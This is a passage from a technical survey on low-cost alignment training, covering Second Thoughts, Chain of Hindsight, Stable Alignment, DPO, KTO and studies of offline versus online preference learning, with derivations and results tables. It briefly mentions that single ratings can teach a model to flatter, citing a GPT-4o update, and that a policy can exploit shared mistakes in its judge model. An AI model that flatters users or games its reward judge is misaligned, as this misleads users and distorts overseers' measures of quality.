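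The third dataset, ETHICS, comes from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Liu and colleagues used its section on deontology, the branch of ethics concerned with duties and rules. Workers wrote everyday requests and possible excuses for refusing them. Someone asked to walk a dog might reasonably reply that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not that the neighbors don't walk theirs. Five other workers judged each example, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed.

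| Dataset | Text to correct | Corrected text | Human work behind the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | Immoral action | Moral action | Workers wrote both actions |
| MIC | Chatbot reply that conflicts with a rule rated 4 or 5 for severity | Aligned answer | Workers wrote the rules, compared the replies with them, rated severity and wrote better answers |
| ETHICS, deontology | Unreasonable excuse | Reasonable excuse | Workers wrote both excuses, and five others checked each one |

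### The cheapest chain of edits

Nobody edited the bad texts into the good ones. A program infers the edits by finding the cheapest way to turn one text into the other, using only insertions, deletions and replacements of single tokens. Let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of turning the first $i$ tokens of the bad text into the first $j$ tokens of the good one. Then

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases} D(i-1,j)+c_{\text{del}}\\ D(i,j-1)+c_{\text{ins}}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c_{\text{rep}}\,\mathbb{1}(s_i\neq t_j),\end{cases}$$

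where $s_i$ and $t_j$ are the current tokens of the two texts, and the three values of $c$ are the costs of a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 0 when the two tokens match, so keeping a token is free.

Suppose that a cashier gives someone too much change. The bad response is "I kept the change" and the good one is "I gave back the change". If each word is one token and every operation costs 1, the program fills in this table from the top left:

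| | Start | I | gave | back | the | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **I** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **kept** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **the** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **change** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the total number of edits, 2. Tracing the path back from there recovers the edits, which replace "kept" with "gave" and then insert "back". Inserting "gave" and then replacing "kept" with "back" also takes two edits.

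Liu and colleagues ran the program with five different sets of weights for the edit operations, so one pair of texts could produce several chains of edits. For example, if a replacement has a weight of 2 and the other operations have a weight of 1, deleting "kept" and inserting both new words adds up to 3, the same as a replacement plus an insertion.

The chain of edits with the lowest total weight may not be how a person would revise the text, because the weights ignore meaning. In an ETHICS example from Liu and colleagues' appendix, someone asked to brush their teeth before bed replies "But I don't like minty toothpaste". The reasonable excuse in the dataset is "But I just finished brushing my teeth". The two excuses share only "But I". If every operation has a weight of 1, changing the first into the second takes four replacements and an insertion, which amounts to writing a new answer.

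### Training on the edits

The program translates each chain into ordinary language, for example as an instruction to replace "kept" with "gave". GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters, then trains on the context, the bad text, the edits and the good text, in that order, using the usual loss for predicting the next token. Given a new context and a bad text, the trained model writes a chain of edits and then the corrected text.

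Many of the corrections were harmless but irrelevant. In one story, Jerry called his friends pigs because they ate lunch together, and the model changed this to Jerry telling them that his favorite ice cream was chocolate. Liu and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage to make the corrections fit their context. They created bad examples for this stage without new labels by pairing each context with a good response to a different context.

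They tried two versions of this stage. In adversarial imitation learning, a second language model trains only on the mismatched examples. The main model then earns more for tokens that this adversary considers unlikely. For a token $a$ that follows the text $s$, the objective is

$$-\log \pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s) + \alpha \log \pi(a\mid s),$$

minus a KL penalty. Here $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\alpha$, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.2, balances the two terms. A token with a probability of 0.5 under the adversary earns 0.69 from the first term, and one with a probability of 0.05 earns 3.00.

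The other version, value modeling, trains a classifier to estimate the probability $f$ that a response fits its context. The reward is

$$r = \sigma(\log f) = \frac{f}{1+f},$$

so a response with a 90% chance of fitting earns 0.47 and one with a 10% chance earns 0.09. Despite its name, value modeling does not score moral values. The classifier learns to tell matched responses from mismatched ones, and both kinds are morally acceptable.

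Liu and colleagues call Second Thoughts offline, but its value-modeling version relies on a learned reward and scores text that the model generates. It therefore saves only on new human labels, one of the three savings described at the start.

### The human evaluation

Liu and colleagues recruited 297 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, and assigned 99 to each dataset. Participants rated how much each correction improved the original text's alignment with human values, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to an extreme extent). They did not know which method had produced each correction. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these ratings.

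| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.48 ± 1.47 | 2.88 ± 1.69 | 2.11 ± 1.75 |
| GPT-2 with DExperts | 4.47 ± 1.69 | 4.68 ± 1.33 | 4.30 ± 1.60 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.28 ± 1.92 | 3.02 ± 1.56 | 2.96 ± 1.49 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.20 ± 1.54 | 3.92 ± 1.65 | 3.06 ± 1.40 |
| Second Thoughts, edits only | 3.80 ± 1.71 | 4.87 ± 1.47 | 3.86 ± 1.48 |
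| Second Thoughts, adversarial imitation | 4.55 ± 1.53 | 5.40 ± 1.46 | 5.04 ± 1.41 |
| Second Thoughts, value modeling | 4.85 ± 1.65 | 5.48 ± 1.37 | 5.57 ± 1.18 |

The best version's lead over InstructGPT ranges from 0.65 points on Moral Stories to 2.51 on ETHICS, but individual ratings varied widely. If they were normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of Second Thoughts would be higher than one of InstructGPT about 61% of the time on Moral Stories, 77% on MIC and 91% on ETHICS. The best version also scored higher than InstructGPT for coherence, with 5.26 against 4.89 on Moral Stories, 5.88 against 4.80 on MIC and 6.03 against 4.34 on ETHICS.

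DExperts is a fairer comparison because it used the same small GPT-2 and the same data. It steers the model's choice of words with two other models, one trained on aligned text and one on unaligned text. Second Thoughts scored higher on all three datasets, but by only 0.38 points on Moral Stories. When trained on edits alone, without the reinforcement learning stage, it scored below DExperts on Moral Stories and ETHICS. That stage was meant to improve coherence, but it also accounts for much of the gain in alignment. This may be because raters find it hard to call a correction an improvement if it ignores the situation.

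A transfer test provides better evidence for the edits themselves. Liu and colleagues trained the model on one dataset, then tested it on two small, unseen ones, TruthfulQA and a set of examples about being helpful, honest and harmless. After a quarter of a pass through Moral Stories or MIC, the versions with reinforcement learning outperformed InstructGPT on TruthfulQA. Removing the chains of edits reduced performance substantially, especially during the first pass through the data. However, training on ETHICS helped little on the second test set. Adding more chains per pair did not always improve performance, and the best amount was two to three times the original data.

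A person can also repair a bad correction by changing one of its edits. In an example from MIC, a user asks what to grab within five feet to put out a fire, and the model's correction is to run and call for help. Someone changed the edit to "will take something like sand", and the model added "to avoid injuring myself", so the person supplied almost all of the new answer. In a separate test with 100 raters, corrections repaired this way scored between 5.16 and 5.28 for alignment, compared with 3.47 to 4.62 for InstructGPT after people had rewritten its prompts.

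### Limits of the method and its raters

A chain of edits takes up space in the model's input, so the method can't handle very long texts. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the model would need retraining on new human demonstrations as values change.

The ratings depended on who gave them. On a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican, each step towards Republican was associated with a 0.16-point lower rating for the best version. Over the whole scale, that adds up to 0.96 points, which is more than that version's lead over InstructGPT on Moral Stories. People who cared more about alignment with human values gave higher ratings. Together, the rater characteristics in the analysis explained only 14% of the variation. The analysis did not cover ratings of InstructGPT, so it can't show whether politics affected the gap between the two models.

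### Testing the claim of no extra labeling

Second Thoughts needs no extra labeling only in the narrow sense that Liu and colleagues collected no new human judgments for training. People had already done a great deal of work on the pairs. The deontology part of ETHICS has about 25,000 examples, so five checks of each come to more than 125,000 judgments, not counting the examples Hendrycks and colleagues rejected. MIC's annotators completed 114,000 sets of ratings, rules and rewritten answers. If each of the 14,000 original Moral Stories took ten minutes to write, which is only a guess, the writing cost at least \$35,000.

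The method also relied on the kind of rating that Liu and colleagues considered too costly, since they selected MIC examples by severity, which people rated on a five-point scale. These ratings are rough; when Ziems and colleagues tested how well people could reproduce them, the correlation was only 0.30. The severity score also measures how serious the rule is, so a reply that breaks a serious rule slightly gets the same score as one that breaks it flagrantly.

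A developer concerned with a value that no dataset covers, such as medical confidentiality, would have to pay for new pairs. Liu and colleagues describe data labeled with human values as costly and scarce. Pairs may cost more than judgments because somebody has to write the better text. In Wu and colleagues' project, writing an answer took more than twice as long as marking and correcting the errors in one.

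The comparison with InstructGPT gave Second Thoughts a further advantage. Second Thoughts had trained on each benchmark's training examples, while InstructGPT was given none of them, only a short, slightly ungrammatical instruction. For ETHICS, the instruction was to make the sentence "align with deontology". Liu and colleagues kept the instructions simple because they expected ordinary users to do the same. The comparison is a reasonable test of convenience, but it doesn't show that learning from edits works better than learning from ratings.

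Liu and colleagues also list InstructGPT among the methods that need no extra human labeling. This fits their definition because OpenAI had already paid its raters, and anyone could use the model without hiring more. By that definition, though, almost any finished model or dataset is free of labeling costs.

A fairer test would train both methods on the same pairs. Each pair contains a better and a worse response to one context, so an ordinary reward model could use it as a preference comparison. None of the seven methods that Liu and colleagues compared with their own was RLHF trained on these pairs. Their results support reusing existing data but don't show whether edits are the best way to reuse it.

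### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) reused ordinary comparisons, including the summarization and Anthropic comparisons described earlier and 19,578 from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with web searches.

Each training sequence contains the question, the word "Bad" with the losing answer, and the word "Good" with the winning one. The usual next-token loss trains the model to predict the answers but not the labels. Because the model predicts the second answer with the first in its context, it can learn how they differ. It could also copy the first answer, so training hides up to 5% of the previous tokens at random. When the model is in use, the developer adds "Good" to the prompt to request the better kind of answer.

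Chain of Hindsight needs the original comparisons, but no reward model, fresh samples or new labels. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel hired 75 people to evaluate the results. Averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, these raters preferred its summaries in 45.3% of cases and PPO's in 30.8%. For dialogue, the figures were 36.9% and 23.4%. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning with small models, and training on long sequences of feedback takes more compute.

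The feedback could also be a sentence, such as one calling an answer a good summary. These sentences came from templates based on the existing ratings, so they contained no new human criticism. They made little difference. Raters who compared models trained with and without them called a tie 74.3% of the time.

### Stable Alignment

Other models can also supply the judgments and revisions. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built three simulated societies of 100 agents each. Two ran on versions of GPT-3 and the third on GPT-4. An agent answered a question, its neighbors rated the answer and explained what was wrong with it, and the agent revised it. ChatGPT also rated the answers as an outside observer. The simulation produced 169,000 training examples containing ratings, written feedback and revisions.

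Their training method, Stable Alignment, uses these examples to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate good answers, criticize answers and revise bad ones. For imitation and revision, it compares the best-rated answer in a small batch with the others:

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\; 0\}.$$

$J_i$ is the usual next-token loss on answer $i$, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, and $r_i$ is the answer's rating. $M$ sets how far apart the losses should be, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $M = 0.1$, an answer rated three points below the best adds nothing to the penalty once its loss is at least 0.3 higher. The penalty therefore pushes the model to make an answer less likely the further its rating falls below the best.

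Liu, Yang and colleagues tested how often each model chose the aligned response in the same three datasets. All the methods below except ChatGPT started from LLaMA 7B, a Meta model, and the trained ones could use the data from the simulation:

| Model or method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 46% | 38% | 41% |
| RLHF, open-source version | 52% | 57% | 53% |
| Chain of Hindsight | 54% | 54% | 56% |
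| DPO | 63% | 61% | 57% |
| RRHF, which learns from ranked answers | 74% | 67% | 63% |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Stable Alignment, all stages | 78% | 73% | 65% |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 79% | 76% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the ratings for Second Thoughts, since choosing a good response is easier than writing one. But Liu, Yang and colleagues did not train on the benchmarks' own data, so their test better measures how well a method generalizes. Chain of Hindsight also loses its clear advantage over RLHF on this test, scoring two or three points higher on two datasets and three points lower on the other.

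Adding the stages with written feedback and revisions improved results by three to eight points over training on rated answers alone. These stages helped more when the researchers put a harmful answer into the prompt, raising human ratings from 6.27 to 8.23 on a ten-point scale. This suggests that learning to revise is most useful for the problem Second Thoughts addresses.

Stable Alignment collected no new human ratings for training, but it still depended on human work. Its 9,662 questions came from Anthropic's human preference dataset, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback. The approach passes on judgments that other companies paid for, including any mistakes. Liu, Yang and colleagues warn that the simulated agents may mostly reflect mainstream values, and that representing other groups could require models trained on those groups' data.

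| Method | From people | From other models | Reward model for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Thoughts | Written or labeled pairs of good and bad texts | Chatbot replies in MIC | A coherence classifier in the best version |
| Chain of Hindsight | Comparisons of whole answers | The answers that people compared | None |
| Stable Alignment | Questions, and the feedback that trained ChatGPT | Answers, ratings, criticism and revisions | None |

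### Edits that people make themselves

More recent work records revisions that respond to an actual complaint. CH-Wang and colleagues found that training on their passage-by-passage rewrites worked better than training on full rewrites, which supports the idea that local edits make good training data. But the raters' marks were new labels, so the method saves less human effort than Second Thoughts.

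People who use writing or programming assistants already edit the results for their own purposes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that each edit can provide three kinds of training signal. The edited text is an example to imitate, the edited and original texts form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a quantity to reduce. If a user changed "I kept the change" to "I gave back the change", for example, that quantity could be the two edits calculated above. They prove that methods based on each signal have different strengths, depending on the users, the data and the model. In tests on two tasks, combining all three worked better than using any one alone.

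Many users don't edit an answer they dislike or say what is wrong with it. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) pairs conversations with users' written reactions to the answers. These reactions revealed more cases of dissatisfaction than the messages users had sent to the chatbot. A model used the reactions to rewrite answers that users had found irrelevant, badly presented or wrong in scope, and the rewrites became training data. However, users still have to write their reactions down, whereas edits accumulate during ordinary use.

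Edits from ordinary use require no new labels, but they record what one user wanted from one text. Someone may edit a report to correct a false figure or to hide an embarrassing one, and counting the changed words doesn't distinguish the two. A developer who wants to teach honesty this way would still need a person or another model to select which edits to learn from.

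## Direct preference optimization and the question of fresh samples

Second Thoughts reduced the need for new labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) still needs someone to judge pairs of answers, but it removes the separate reward model and the need to generate answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), where they trained the policy on the preference pairs with a single loss.

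DPO soon became the usual low-cost alternative to PPO. Researchers have since argued over how much performance a policy loses when it never trains on its own answers.

### From the penalized objective to one loss

The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective that PPO pursues. With $Z(x)$ as the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, the best policy for it, described earlier, is

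$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this for the reward shows why $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For each prompt, the objective becomes

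$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, so the sum would include about $10^{51}$ answers of just ten tokens. DPO avoids it because the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss:

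$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

This is the ordinary reward model loss, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of the reward. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The loss has no separate term for the KL penalty, since $\beta$ and the reference policy already appear in it.

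In theory, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the pairs cover every answer the policy might give. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of those answers, so in practice the two methods can produce different policies.

### One pair worked through

Suppose that partway through training the winning answer has a log-ratio of 0.5 and the losing answer has a log-ratio of −0.3. The policy is then 1.65 times as likely as the reference policy to write the winner ($e^{0.5}$) and 0.74 times as likely to write the loser ($e^{-0.3}$). With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. This gap implies a 52% chance that the winner is preferred, so the loss is $-\log 0.52 \approx 0.65$.

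The loss has hardly moved from its starting value of 0.69, when the policy and the reference are identical. To predict the winner with 73% confidence, as in the earlier example with a gap of 1, the log-ratios would have to differ by 10. Because log-ratios add up over tokens, small changes to each token are enough. If both answers have 100 tokens, the policy can reach that difference by making each token of the winner 5% more likely and each token of the loser 5% less likely.

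The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1.0 and −1.8 give the same loss of 0.65, although the policy is now only 0.37 times as likely as the reference to write the answer that people preferred. The loss does not control where the removed probability goes, so it may go to answers that nobody has judged.

### Single marks instead of pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), mentioned earlier as a use for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, needs no pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues published it in 2024. The method takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If $h$ is an answer's log-ratio and $z$ is the reference point, the losses are

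$$\lambda_{+}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(h-z))\big]\ \text{for a good answer},\qquad \lambda_{-}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-h))\big]\ \text{for a bad one}.$$

The reference point estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the starting model. KTO calculates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, so it needs no fresh samples. Developers can use the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ to correct for having many more marks of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

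The DPO loss updates the policy more strongly as the policy's predictions get worse. The KTO loss makes only small updates when a prediction is either very good or very bad, so a label that contradicts nearly everything the policy has learned has little effect. This protects against careless raters, but it can also keep the policy from learning from a hard example that a rater labeled correctly.

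Ratings of single responses are easy to collect because chatbot users supply them without being asked to compare anything. But they can teach a model to flatter, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update.

### Scoring a fixed set of answers

A developer can also keep the reward model and give up only the sampling of fresh answers. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on public human comparisons and used it to score about 100,000 existing answers. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on those answers in three ways. Filtering keeps only answers with above-average scores. Weighting keeps all of them but multiplies each one's loss by $e^{r/5}$, where $r$ is its normalized score. Conditioning includes the score in the prompt during training, so that the model learns what an answer with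 that score looks like. When the model is in use, the prompt specifies a high score. SteerLM used the same principle with human ratings.

| Method | GPT-4's rating out of 10 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.45 | Not reported |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Weighting | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditioning | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Only conditioning matched PPO, and it took 9% of PPO's computing time. Weighting did worse than no preference training, possibly because the weights were too mild. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so the best of these answers counted only $e \approx 2.7$ times as much as the worst, and the model kept imitating both. Conditioning uses bad answers without teaching the model to give them by default. When the researchers asked the model trained this way for an answer scoring −5 to a question about time management, it replied with an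 unrelated request to write Python code.

The test had only 160 prompts, and the people who ranked the answers considered richness, clarity and friendliness but not truth. GPT-4's grading also seems to have been lenient about truth. The two models gave incompatible figures for how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. GPT-4 gave 9 out of 10 to the conditioned model's answer of 200 million, and 7 to the PPO model's answer of 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute.

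### The case for training offline

Hu and colleagues' computing figures show why offline training appeals to developers. Their PPO system ran on 12 machines with eight GPUs each, and its parts had to wait for one another's results. The offline methods used four machines and a loss much like that of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that they had not fully optimized the PPO system, so further optimization would narrow the gap.

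DPO also saves memory because it needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference policy. A developer can calculate the reference probabilities once, before training, and then unload the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training much simpler to implement and more stable.

Early comparisons suggested that these savings did not reduce quality. Rafailov and colleagues first trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a classifier supplying the preferences. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the classifier's own scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles,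 which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

In later comparisons, better-tuned versions of PPO outperformed DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), improved PPO's implementation and found that it beat DPO in all their tests, including programming contests. Ivison, Wang and colleagues reported in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that PPO led by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. They also found that better preference data made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm, with gains of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness.

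Such comparisons of DPO and PPO cannot show how much fresh samples help, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. PPO learns from new answers, but it also has a reward model, a value function and a different loss. A fair test has to change the samples and keep everything else the same.

### The same loss, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran that test at Google DeepMind. They used a relative of DPO called IPO, whose loss for one pair is

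$$(h_w-h_l-c)^2.$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, and $c$ is a target for the gap between them. DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens, whereas IPO's is lowest when the gap equals $c$. The same formula works on old or new pairs, unlike PPO's.

In the offline version, the policy trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online version, a separate preference model first trained on the same set. The policy then generated two answers to each prompt, the preference model picked the better one, and the policy trained on the resulting pair. "Online" means only that the policy sampled new answers; neither version used new human labels.

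The researchers did this on four datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots. They tested each policy at many points in training and plotted its win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model, so they could compare the quality each method reached at the same divergence.

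Both methods showed overoptimization, but at a given divergence the online policy generally performed better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was large on the summary and helpfulness datasets and smaller on the other two. Offline training had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for it but only one setting for the online version.

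In games and robotics, an agent that interacts with its environment receives true rewards that a fixed dataset lacks. The result here is less obvious because the online policy learned from a preference model trained only on the offline policy's data.

### Five explanations

Tang and colleagues proposed five reasons for the online lead and tested each one.

| Proposed reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
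| Online training covers more varied answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| A policy judges pairs less accurately than a separate preference model | Compare their choices, then check whether accuracy predicts quality | The policy is less accurate, but accuracy did not predict quality |
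| The loss works by contrasting winners with losers | Only imitate the winner of each pair, online and offline | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | The gap shrank slowly and did not close |

The shuffling test is the most informative. If the saved pairs stay in their original order, offline training on them repeats the online run step by step. Shuffling changes only the order, yet it removed most of the advantage on three datasets. Online training therefore helped because each pair came from roughly the policy that was learning from it. A little shuffling did no harm, so the match did not have to be exact, which is encouraging for teams that collect judgments in batches, as Anthropic did.

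The final online policy wrote much better answers than the starting model, but training an offline policy on pairs of those answers improved it very little. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model. A developer buying labels may therefore get less value from judgments of a stronger model's answers than from judgments of its own model's current answers.

The third test compared how well policies pick the better of two answers with how well they write answers, which DPO's derivation treats as a single skill. Offline policies learned to pick the winner in 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs. Online policies did no better than guessing on those pairs but wrote better answers. During training, the offline policies' probability of writing the winning answers fell, and their probability of writing the losing answers fell further, as in the earlier example with log-ratios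 of −1.0 and −1.8.

When the policy was trained only to imitate the winning answers, offline training on the shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training, so the variety of the answers may account for most of the gap under that simpler loss. Larger policies also made better use of the shuffled pairs on two of the three tasks in that test. The importance of order may therefore depend on both the loss and the size of the model.

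### What the golden judge can't show

Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on each human dataset, then used it to relabel the pairs and determine the win rates, so no person judged any of these policies. The design follows Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimization.

It also makes the labels cleaner than those from human raters, who get tired and apply their standards far less consistently. The golden judge applies the same standard every time, and the training labels always agree with the final test.

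A subtler problem could bias the comparison towards online training. The golden judge and the smaller preference model belong to the same model family and were trained on the same prompts and answers, so they may share mistakes. An online policy that exploited such a mistake would score higher with both, though a human reader might see no improvement. The golden judge is also least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data, and a policy that keeps sampling can drift towards such answers.

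The study did not count computation in its budget, although the online version had to generate answers and train a second model. Its policies were small and old by current standards, and it did not test PPO. It shows convincingly that fresh samples help when a consistent judge is available, but it can't show how large the advantage would be if people did the judging.

### Why each round improves the next

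Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theory of how fresh samples could help without clever exploration. They studied a version of DPO that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of answers, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the new pairs.

Their argument depends on coverage, meaning how well a policy's answers reveal what the ideal policy would do. If the starting model almost never writes the kind of answer that people like best, pairs of its answers contain little information about that kind. One round of training makes such answers a bit more common, so the next batch is more informative, the next update is more accurate, and the cycle repeats.

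Let $C$ measure how poor the starting model's coverage is, $\varepsilon$ the error the developer will accept, and $R$ the greatest distance at which the ideal policy may lie. Leaving out constants, the number of labels needed grows as

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{offline},\qquad \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\,C\Big\}\times\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\ \text{in rounds}.$$

With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training would need a million labels, while training in rounds would need about 42,500, split over four or five batches. The omitted constants could change both figures a great deal, but the contrast comes from the structure of the formulas. Poor coverage increases the number of labels offline training needs for every gain in precision, whereas in rounds it adds labels mainly at the start.

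The offline figure is a worst case, and the proof assumes a simple type of policy, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a judge who shares those preferences. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the experiments are an important check on the proof's result.

For Reddit summaries, Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of fresh pairs with five passes over the pairs from the first round. The repeated passes stopped helping after the first and sometimes made the model worse, while the fresh pairs kept improving it. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length:

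| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.0% |
| Fixed pairs, three passes | 41.3% |
| Fresh pairs, first round | 39.8% |
| Fresh pairs, second round | 43.2% |
| Fresh pairs, third round | 45.4% |

Training on the fixed pairs produced 69% of the total gain and a slightly higher score on TruthfulQA, 57.2% against 55.5%. Many developers could reasonably stop at that stage.

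Extra rounds can do harm if each one measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original. REBEL, a method that learns from differences in reward, does this, so its effect compounds with each round. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, one round raises the better answer's share to 73%, and five rounds would raise it to more than 99%. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the compounding kept improving and reached 44.1%.

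### Half the gain without new samples

If some of the online advantage comes from the separate preference model, a developer could keep that model and skip the sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) that earlier researchers overlooked this possibility. They trained a preference model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same pairs. The preference model's probabilities were closer to the true ones than the DPO policy's, and it was better at picking the best and worst of several new answers.

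The researchers trace the difference to flexibility. A reward model's last layer produces only one number, while a DPO policy's preference depends on the probability of every token, so the policy can fit random quirks in the data far more easily. When they flipped labels at random, the policy memorized the flipped labels, but the reward model could not.

DP3O first trains a preference model, then runs DPO with a mixture of that model's probabilities and the original labels. Suppose the preference model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance of being preferred. With equal weight on both sources, the policy's target is 80%, the average of 60% and 100%. The target reward gap is therefore $\log 4 \approx 1.4$, rather than one that keeps growing.

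The controlled test used Anthropic's comparisons, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and another golden judge. The table gives the average win rate against the starting model's answers and the preferred answers in the dataset, including results after the researchers deliberately flipped some labels:

| Method | Hours | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
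| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| DPO in three rounds | 2.67 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed only half the gap between ordinary and repeated DPO, although Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of repeated DPO. It is still a good trade-off, since it needed 36% of the extra time that repeated DPO took. In larger tests without a golden judge, DP3O raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate over ordinary DPO from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. The two methods tied on MT-Bench.

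The case for fresh samples is weaker when many labels are wrong, as the columns with flipped labels show. With 30% of the labels flipped, repeated DPO fell behind DP3O, and with 45% flipped it did far worse than ordinary DPO. A preference model trained on bad labels mislabels new samples, and each round trains the policy on more of these errors. Human labels are rarely that noisy. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, the rate we would expect if each made independent mistakes on 16% of comparisons. But on a subject where raters do little better than chance, a developer might be wise not to use a model trained on their judgments to label new data.

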